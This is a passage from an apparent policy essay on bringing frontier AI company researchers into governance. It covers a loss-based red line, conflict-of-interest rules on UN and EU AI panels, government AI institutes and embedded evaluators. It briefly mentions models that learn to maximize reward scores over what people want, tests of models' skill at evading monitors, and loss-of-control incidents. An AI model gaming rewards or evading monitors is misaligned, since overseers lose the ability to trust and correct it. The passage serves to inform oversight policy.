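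A drafter would naturally try to fix this with a number. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, together with other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next, at each of N places in a text, then

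loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI often refers to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

Kaplan, who is a research executive at Anthropic, replied with a comparison of loss and ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of a combined benchmark score:

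| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If the rule had set the limit at a loss of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is because companies train models in two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, which can greatly increase its ability without changing its pretraining loss.

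A participant in the interviews had described the general problem a year earlier, saying that the more concrete the red line, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk. A loss limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that badly designed rewards can teach models to maximize scores instead of doing what people want, so the limit could make the danger worse. Companies would also be hard to compare, because different ways of dividing text into pieces give different scores, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

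Kaplan works for OpenAI's competitor, and OpenAI never proposed using loss alone. But the objection doesn't depend on trusting Kaplan's motives, because the figures can be checked against OpenAI's own published curve and public benchmarks. A drafting group that accepted it might revise the Beijing proposal as follows. The right-hand column is an illustration, built from Kaplan's suggestions and those of the interviewees:

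| First draft | Objection | Possible redraft |
|---|---|---|
| No system may "improve itself" | Covers harmless automatic tuning | Covers the use of a frontier model to develop its successor |
| "Explicit human approval" | Someone can approve work without reading it | A named person reviews specified test results before internal use begins |
| One fixed limit on loss | Misses gains from reinforcement learning | Several measures, including ability after full training and skill at evading monitors |
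| The company certifies compliance | Nobody outside can verify it | Resident outside auditors, and regular reports on how far AI has sped up research |

The redraft is harder to evade, but it relies on judgement at every step, which gives more power to whoever interprets the test results. A single number is easier to understand, and a company can't argue its way out of it. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A sceptical official might also notice that reporting duties cost companies less than a ban, and ask whether the researchers prefer them for purely technical reasons.

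If the auditors find a problem, it is up to politicians, not engineers, to decide what should happen, including whether a government orders a pause and who bears the loss.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some critics object to giving company researchers a larger role. They argue that technical knowledge is not neutral, because the people who have it also choose which problems to study and how to describe them. Strauss and colleagues give the example of bias. Companies increasingly treat it as part of a model's personality, to be corrected before release, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system would care about the pattern of its decisions after release. If engineers define the problem, the draft rules may never address the applicant's concern.

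Migineishvili and colleagues add that rules built around measurable risks can leave out harms that are hard to count, including harms to marginalised groups. They also cite work on forest and wildfire management, where AI helps planners survey large areas but offers little to field workers who already know the ground. Officials and software engineers meeting on their own would probably miss that. Companies already supply most of the experts in standards bodies, and Reuel and colleagues warn that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which public rules come to favour the firms they govern.

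The same study of state policy also contains evidence for bringing in more frontier expertise. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the 18 published reports of US state AI committees with a large collection of research on AI risks. The committees covered discrimination and misinformation about as often as the researchers did. But none discussed AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 48% of the research documents, and only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the research documents were chosen for their focus on risk. Still, the committees paid little or no attention to the dangers that company researchers talk about most.

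Dividing the work is the best way to deal with both kinds of omission. People affected by a system can say which harms matter and which trade-offs they would accept, and engineers can say whether a proposed test would detect those harms. Engineers are likely to crowd out other participants when they answer both questions, or when the discussion is too technical for anyone else to follow. *Spanning the boundaries between policy, politics and science to solve wicked problems*, a paper on policy advice, reports that translation works better when brokers connect new knowledge to what policymakers already know. More people at a forum will understand an explanation that starts from aircraft inspections than one that starts from loss curves.

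Governments can turn to former employees and outside testers instead of current researchers. Former employees' knowledge of why certain tests failed stays useful for years, but their knowledge of particular models soon goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in July 2026 might have known nothing about any of the three internal models on Kaplan's charts.

Outside testers can stay up to date if companies let them in. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report (in German as uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public therefore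 had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Testers also depend on the people whose work they examine. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about specific passages for its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. Someone at Anthropic had to know those answers and have permission to share them. Government AI institutes that test models need the same help. Researchers who would never attend a governance forum can provide it remotely, and outside testers can then present the findings there.

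## Seats on scientific panels and conflicts of interest

Outside testers can pass on some of what companies know, but governments also take advice from standing scientific panels, which have to decide whether company researchers may be members. The people who know most about frontier models are paid by the companies being assessed. A panel that excludes them may end up describing outdated systems, but the public may lose trust in one that includes them, even if every member is honest. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

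Researchers can have a conflict of interest because of company stock as well as salary. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million of stock in a company, and a panel's findings lead to a rule that lowers the company's value by 2%. The researcher loses $100,000. Few scientists would falsify a finding to avoid that loss, but some might ask for slightly stronger evidence before accepting a finding that could lead to such a rule. If enough advisers are biased in the same direction, the result is regulatory capture. Capture can also happen without payment, if companies supply most of a panel's evidence or if its members trained with company staff and hope to work with them again.

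### The UN's forty experts

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish one report a year, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 won a seat.

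The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected to the UN's role rather than the members' employers, calling the panel and the Geneva Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine complained of a possible conflict of interest over the links between Russia's nominee and a state-owned bank.

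Four members work mainly at American technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each:

| Member | Employer and post | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft, head of the AI for Good Lab in Kenya | AI for global problems, with governments, non-profits and universities |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind, leader of AI research and healthcare innovation | Medical imaging and robotics |
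| Maximilian Nickel | Meta, research director | Alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce, chief scientist (also a Stanford professor) | AI agents, generative AI and trust |

Only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI, and it describes work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and governance rather than on training models. Barral's employer builds frontier models, but the biography describes work on health. Tadesse's lab doesn't build frontier models, and Savarese's employer, Salesforce, sells business software and isn't usually counted among the frontier developers. The biographies are only two or three sentences long, so Barral or Savarese may know more about the most advanced systems than theirs suggest.

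None of the 40 biographies lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic does have a seat on a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency convened in July 2026. Companies are represented there by their leaders, as they were at the summits. The members include an Anthropic co-founder and the chief executives of Amazon and Salesforce, according to Common Dreams.

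The selection rules make it harder for researchers at American companies to join the scientific panel. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same affiliation. Most frontier AI companies are American, and an American at one of them, such as OpenAI, would have had to compete with American academics for one of two seats. Both seats went to university academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The four members from technology companies come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The UN's figures don't break down applicants by employer, so outsiders can't tell whether company researchers were rejected or never applied.

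Diplomats tightened the conflict-of-interest rule while negotiating the panel's terms. A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout the term, but it drops those three adjectives and doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced the members, he described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise protects them from a manager who demands a softer conclusion, but it does little about conflicts of interest from owning shares, because shareholders care about the price without being instructed to.

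### Doubts about the panel's independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had very little time for its first report. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in the three months after its first session in March, and published its preliminary findings on 1 July. A week later, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that readers could not check whether the panel was independent.

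Tucker and colleagues' strongest point is that the panel disclosed too little. It named its donors, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish each member's interests and set up a standing committee that can tell a member to step aside.

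The preliminary report's passage on open-source AI shows why such declarations would help. The panel named Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat as examples of open models, and it has a member from each of those companies. Many experts would have picked some of the same examples, and nothing suggests that the three members asked for the mentions. But without declarations and a record of who stepped aside, readers cannot check whether the members did.

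Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own models and then relied on evidence from developers and people close to them. They cite, for example, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. METR, which publishes such estimates, needs companies' cooperation for some of its work, but it isn't a developer. They also complain that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. But the preliminary report has full sections on human rights and on culture and child safety, although the panel didn't explain how it ranked its topics.

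The critics have interests too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article.

In September 2026 the dispute spread to other funders. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A list of members' current employers would not show such ties.

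Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that increasing one can reduce the other. Governments trust findings more readily when they have helped choose the questions and see their own circumstances reflected in the answers, but scientists lose credibility if governments can remove an uncomfortable result.

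The UN panel's founders limited governments' influence over it. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and some guidance for the panel's work, but richer countries resisted. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of big technology firms, although Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members work for them. Governments failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the members have to write their own. When the members were appointed, Britain's delegate urged them to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Doing so would answer much of the criticism from Tucker and colleagues with little effort.

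### The European Union's stricter rule

The European Union bars company staff from its scientific panel. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts, and the European Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They help it decide which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. They can also send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about such a risk.

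A member with a job at Google could use that power against OpenAI, or decline to use it against Google. The European Commission (2025) therefore wrote into the panel's implementing regulation that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the rule that a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during their term. This rule would exclude all four of the UN panel's members from technology companies.

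Members must update their declarations of interest whenever their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who doesn't. The European Commission publishes the declarations alongside the members' biographies. Most members are academics, who serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of two years.

The employment rule applies only during the term, so it doesn't exclude former company staff. Members include Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI about 20 months before the appointments, and Jacob Hilton, who worked there until 2023. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is also a member. Outside testers like Apollo may need companies' goodwill to get access to new models, and a rule about jobs and contracts doesn't cover goodwill.

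Some campaigners wanted a tougher standard. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Former employees who had kept their company shares would pass the employment test but probably fail this one.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Commission's notice lists these topics but gives no conclusions, and doesn't mention any evidence from company researchers. Eight days before the meeting, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had led work on monitoring models' written reasoning. By the time of the meeting,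 Brundage's inside knowledge of OpenAI was two years old, and Hilton's was older.

### Advice from industry on the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023, gives industry a smaller role than the UN panel does. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes a process inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Those experts could comment on drafts of the May 2024 interim edition and record dissent. Ireland's representative, for example, found the tone too negative. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a separate group of senior advisers, some from industry, also contributed.

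The British government gave Bengio, the chair, full editorial control, so an adviser from a company could point out that a claim was out of date but could not keep an awkward finding out of the text. Industry advisers' contributions were also limited because the writers relied on published sources and had no way to take in companies' confidential data. An adviser who knew that an unpublished test had failed might have steered the writers away from a mistake, but the writers could not have cited the result.

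Pouget and colleagues think no single body can solve this problem. Insisting on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. If a report uses company data instead, commercial and legal interests may affect what the companies share. Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports: a slow, broad one from the UN with governments deeply involved, and a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI led by independent scientists. The UN has since set up a panel that tries to be broad, independent and fast at once.

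Giving so much control to a chair also makes the chair's own ties more important. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that in April 2025 the British government announced a non-competitive £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason the government gave was Bengio's position as chair of the report. Bengio later joined the advisory board of a research funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl objects that nobody has shown who checks how these roles fit together, not that any one of them is improper.

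Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. Because so many leading researchers now work at companies, excluding company staff can concentrate influence among the few independent experts.

### Conflict rules and timetables elsewhere

Other scientific bodies have dealt with experts' financial ties for much longer. Tucker and colleagues compare the rules at the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU. The table sets these beside the two AI panels:

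| Body | Treatment of members' interests | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Five to seven years per assessment |
| WHO | Disclosure before meetings and reports | Varies with the subject |
| European Medicines Agency | Public, searchable database of individual forms | Medicine by medicine |
| UN panel on AI | Compulsory disclosure, with no duty to publish | One report a year |
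| EU panel on AI | Published declarations, and no job or contract with a provider | Advice as the AI Office needs it |

Tucker and colleagues prefer the medicines agency's approach for the UN panel. The agency is also the closest parallel to the panel, because drug companies, like AI companies, hold much of the evidence about their own products. A drug company submits its trial results and answers the agency's questions, but its staff don't vote on whether the drug is safe.

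The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, requires its experts to declare interests including investments, jobs, consultancies and research funding, according to its *Trusted science*. The declaration also covers activities that ended within the past five years, and experts update it at least once a year. A similar form for AI experts would show a professor's recent consulting for Google as clearly as a Google scientist's salary.

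The IPCC's timetable would not work for AI. Scientists review IPCC drafts repeatedly, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, which gives outsiders many chances to catch a biased claim. But an assessment takes six years. The UN panel's preliminary report cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold during one assessment, if the trend lasted that long.

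A yearly report is more current but leaves less time for review. The panel's next report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. The panel can publish shorter briefs in between, though Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore matter more on a fast panel, because there are fewer reviewers to catch biased claims.

### Leaving company researchers out

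Suppose a panel of 20 experts has to decide whether a widely used safety test still works on the newest models, and some company researchers already know. The panel could draw on their knowledge in several ways, but the simplest option is to do without it, as the EU does with current employees.

The panel would then rely on papers, companies' official documents and outside testers. It might recommend a test that every frontier AI company had abandoned months earlier. The EU can partly make up for this because the Commission can ask providers for the documentation that the AI Act requires, but the UN panel has no such power. Members without inside experience also may not know which documents to request.

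Excluding industry researchers removes the most obvious source of capture, since nobody on the panel would lose a salary or a promotion over a finding. But it doesn't make the evidence independent. If companies publish only the results that make their models look good, even professors with no ties to industry could reach the conclusion the companies wanted. Exclusion makes most sense for panels whose findings can lead directly to enforcement, because even a suspicion of bias could discredit a decision.

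### Members who declare their interests and step aside

A panel could instead admit a few company researchers, publish their jobs and shareholdings, and require recusal, which means leaving the room when a decision affects their employer. In principle this brings in the most knowledge, because a company researcher who reads every draft can correct mistakes that nobody else would have thought to ask about.

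Recusal works well when a panel assesses one product at a time, but less well in frontier AI, where a handful of companies compete and most findings affect all of them. An OpenAI researcher should clearly step aside when the panel judges an OpenAI model. However, a harsh finding about Anthropic also helps OpenAI, and a finding that a safety test is unreliable could lower costs for both companies. A strict recusal rule would keep the researcher out of the discussions where inside knowledge is most useful, while a loose one would leave much of the conflict in place. A reasonable compromise would let the researcher explain the evidence and answer questions, then leave before the other panelists agree on the wording of the findings.

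How a panel makes decisions also affects the risk of capture. If a panel of 20 needs a two-thirds majority, a finding passes with 14 votes, so three company members would need four allies to block it. If the panel needs unanimous agreement, one company member could block a finding or insist on vaguer wording. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus", so how it handles objections from a few members probably matters.

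Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20 people, but none on the committee writing the main report. Company researchers could then help with technical detail without controlling the conclusions. The UN later chose a single panel of 40 that company employees can join.

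Having to disclose their financial interests publicly may also put some researchers off. Few people want strangers to know that they own several million dollars of stock. A panel could publish broad ranges instead of exact sums and let a conflicts committee see the full figures.

### Witnesses without a vote

Company researchers can also give evidence to a panel without joining it. The UN panel could start hearing from them immediately, since the General Assembly has allowed it to consult outside experts informally. It has reason to do so, because its preliminary report called structured dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical" and found the existing channels patchy and irregular.

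Morse and colleagues proposed a more formal version, an industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft report. The council could add a footnote to the final text if all its members agreed. Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more when they are asked at regular intervals. That seems plausible, because a company's lawyers could approve the arrangement once rather than for every meeting.

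Appearing as a witness takes much less of a company researcher's time than a three-year seat. An hour's call might be enough to explain why a test had stopped working. But a witness usually answers only the questions the panel thinks to ask, and the employer may remove the most useful details beforehand. The panel would therefore learn less than from a member, though probably much more than from published papers.

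Witnesses can't block a finding, so the risk of capture is lower, but a persuasive engineer can still influence a panel in an unrecorded private conversation. To reduce that risk, the panel could put the same written questions to several companies and publish the witnesses' names and employers with their answers. Some answers would have to stay confidential, but the panel could still disclose that it had received them. Companies' answers are most informative when they differ. If OpenAI and Google both report that a proposed test is too expensive, they may be right, or they may both want to avoid it.

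### Former employees after a waiting period

A panel could also appoint former employees, who no longer depend on a company for their salary. Their knowledge of its models soon goes out of date, so the length of any waiting period matters. If the EU had required a five-year gap, members of its panel would have had to leave frontier AI companies by June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. With a one-year gap, Brundage and Hilton would both have qualified. Five years is a sensible period for declaring past jobs, as the food safety agency requires, but far too long for a ban in this field.

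A panel member who had been away for a year might not know the answer about the doubtful safety test, but would know whom to ask and which excuses to distrust.

A waiting period doesn't remove every conflict. Someone who has left OpenAI may still own its shares, so a panel should ask members to sell such shares or step aside from decisions about the company. Promises to a former employer can last even longer. A scientist who left Google DeepMind under its lifelong ban on criticism might hesitate to sign a finding that one of its models was unsafe, even though Google has said it won't enforce the ban. Before appointing a scientist, a panel could ask the former employer to release them from such promises in writing.

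A panel member who hopes to return to a frontier AI company also has a conflict of interest, because they have a reason not to offend it. Banning members from returning for a year after their term would reduce this conflict, but it might deter younger researchers, whose knowledge is often the most recent, from joining. Other members may have left a company because they disagreed with it, and may be too ready to believe the worst of it. A panel with former staff from several companies, who left for different reasons, would be less likely to be biased in one direction.

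A panel could combine two of these designs, with a few former employees as members and current company researchers as named witnesses. The report would lose some detail that company researchers could add while drafting, but nobody currently paid by a company would decide its conclusions. The EU panel could already work this way. Before the special meeting in October, Brundage and Hilton could have helped write questions about monitoring for researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the panel could have discussed the written answers without the companies present.

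## Secondments, technical workshops and joint drafting

A panel that sends written questions to companies has to wait for the next round to ask a follow-up. Officials can learn more from a researcher who works on the problem beside them, for a year in a government testing team or for two days over a draft. Such work is closer to a researcher's normal job than giving a speech, and under the decision rule it offers a better chance of changing something. But somebody must pay for the researcher's time, and the researcher may see things that an employer or a rival wants to keep secret.

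### Jobs at government AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest government AI institute, reports having more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Normal civil-service hiring is too slow for this market. People with these skills expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission usually requires open competition for government posts, but it let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without one. It approved types of role in advance instead of each appointment. In return, the institute had to interview candidates several times and report on how it used the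 exemption. The Commission later raised the number of such appointments and extended the arrangement to other public bodies.

Pay is harder to fix. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models, offered £65,000 to £145,000 in September 2026. The top salary is a civil-service base of £74,605 plus a technical allowance of £70,395, and the government adds about £21,600 in pension contributions. At $1.35 to the pound, £145,000 is about $196,000, less than a sixth of what Anthropic spends on its average employee. The institute also offers early access to several companies' unreleased models and opportunities to publish, which could appeal to someone who has spent years getting papers through a publication review.

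The government pays for the red team's work and shares the findings with companies, British officials and other governments. The team has published several papers on attack methods, but it can't safely publish a working attack until the company has fixed the weakness.

The US institute's best-known recruit, Paul Christiano, led work at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people intend. Christiano left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, responsible for designing tests of frontier models. To take the job, Christiano stepped down as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Seven months later the US and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model. Christiano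 had been away from OpenAI for three years, so the appointment is weak evidence that governments can recruit directly from frontier AI companies.

In April 2026 the US institute almost got a director with much more recent experience. Collin Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The Commerce Department chose Burns, then changed its mind during onboarding. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a department official saying only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned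 in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A company researcher who gives up stock for such a job now has to consider that the job could be gone within days.

The institute also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would pay for fewer than eight average Anthropic employees. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could bring the institute more money and attention, but critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials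 could soften the institute's findings to please the industry.

The institute still meets company staff through its testing. The Next Web reports that it carried out more than 40 evaluations from 2024 under agreements with only two companies, then added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Each test gives government engineers a reason to ask company engineers how a model works, whoever runs the institute.

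Recruits can return to industry after working in government. US officials must normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after joining, and can't work on decisions that affect their own sizeable shareholdings. After leaving, they can never represent a company in dealings with the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally. These rules don't stop them from taking a technical job at a frontier AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic within months of leaving. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and their department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Longer bans would reduce conflicts of interest but would deter researchers who see government as a two-year posting.

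### Secondments and fellowships

A secondment is a temporary posting, after which the person returns to their original employer. The British institute lists secondment in its advert as another way to join. Researchers on secondment needn't worry about having a job to return to, and their company may keep paying their salary.

The pay gap makes the cost of a secondment hard to share. An average Anthropic employee costs the company about $640,000 for half a year, while the British institute's top salary for the same period is about $98,000. If the institute paid only that, either the company would have to cover the remaining $542,000 or the researcher would have to accept a large pay cut. A company that covers the difference is making a gift to the institute that tests its models. The secondee also depends on the company for their next promotion.

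Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. The institute sees unreleased models from several companies, so a secondee from OpenAI might be asked to test one of Anthropic's, and Anthropic would have good reason to refuse. The institute could instead put secondees to work on shared tools, such as software for running tests, or on methods that every company can use. It could publish the results and own them outright. This would keep the secondee away from rivals' secrets, but also from many of the urgent cases where recent experience is most valuable.

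Such loans are harder to arrange in the United States. The main law on lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, state governments and non-profits, but not commercial companies. To work at an agency, a company researcher normally has to resign or take leave and become a government employee.

Fellowships are another route into government. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, pay people with technical knowledge to work for politicians or agencies, usually for about a year. The host office gets their expertise for free and owns the memos they write. Donors fund the programmes, so critics have asked whether wealthy people with strong opinions on AI are choosing the staff who advise Congress. Fellowships suit people early in their careers better than senior company researchers, who could forfeit more than a million dollars of stock by leaving for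 a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also learn from company researchers by working beside them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent experts with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices at the "nuts and bolts" level, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

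The companies then negotiated quite different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes those that Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
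| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information outside restricted categories | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavourable |

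Apollo also agreed to publish what OpenAI's researchers tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumour, but a researcher's frank explanation of a failed test may never reach the public in usable form.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can approve individual members of several teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can easily check this point against the published terms. Outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack earlier in the year had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the four teams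 OpenAI chose but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

Anthropic restricts some evaluators too. Reuters describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, started in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company works through evaluators because publishing some safety evidence would help malicious actors or competitors.

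An evaluator's independence is harder to judge when the company being evaluated pays for the work. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, but has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Six days after Amodei's offer, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had called for evaluators with no other significant business with the company. It also asked companies to let evaluators speak to staff one-on-one and to protect them from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rob Reich and Miles Brundage.

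Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the scheme, doubts that the Forum's own members are independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes a network of evaluators that shares funders and former staff with the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. If the company under review offers an evaluator four times their present salary, the evaluator has an obvious reason to be lenient even before joining. The prospect of being invited back could have the same effect. Former company researchers make the best-informed evaluators, but they are also the most likely to receive such offers. A ban on job talks during an assessment and for a few months afterwards would help, and would place little burden on honest evaluators.

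An assessor's role can be hard to distinguish from a contractor's. OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as one of four assessors, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Regulators have not yet settled how much access is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for verifying companies' safety claims, suggests four levels of assurance, from short audits of a system to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. These levels would at least let readers see how thorough an assessment was. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for future legislation. Such legislation could stop companies from choosing their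 own terms.

### Workshops in Washington and San Diego

A short workshop requires much less commitment from a researcher than a secondment does. The safety organisation FAR.AI runs one series on policy and another on alignment, and their guest lists are useful to compare.

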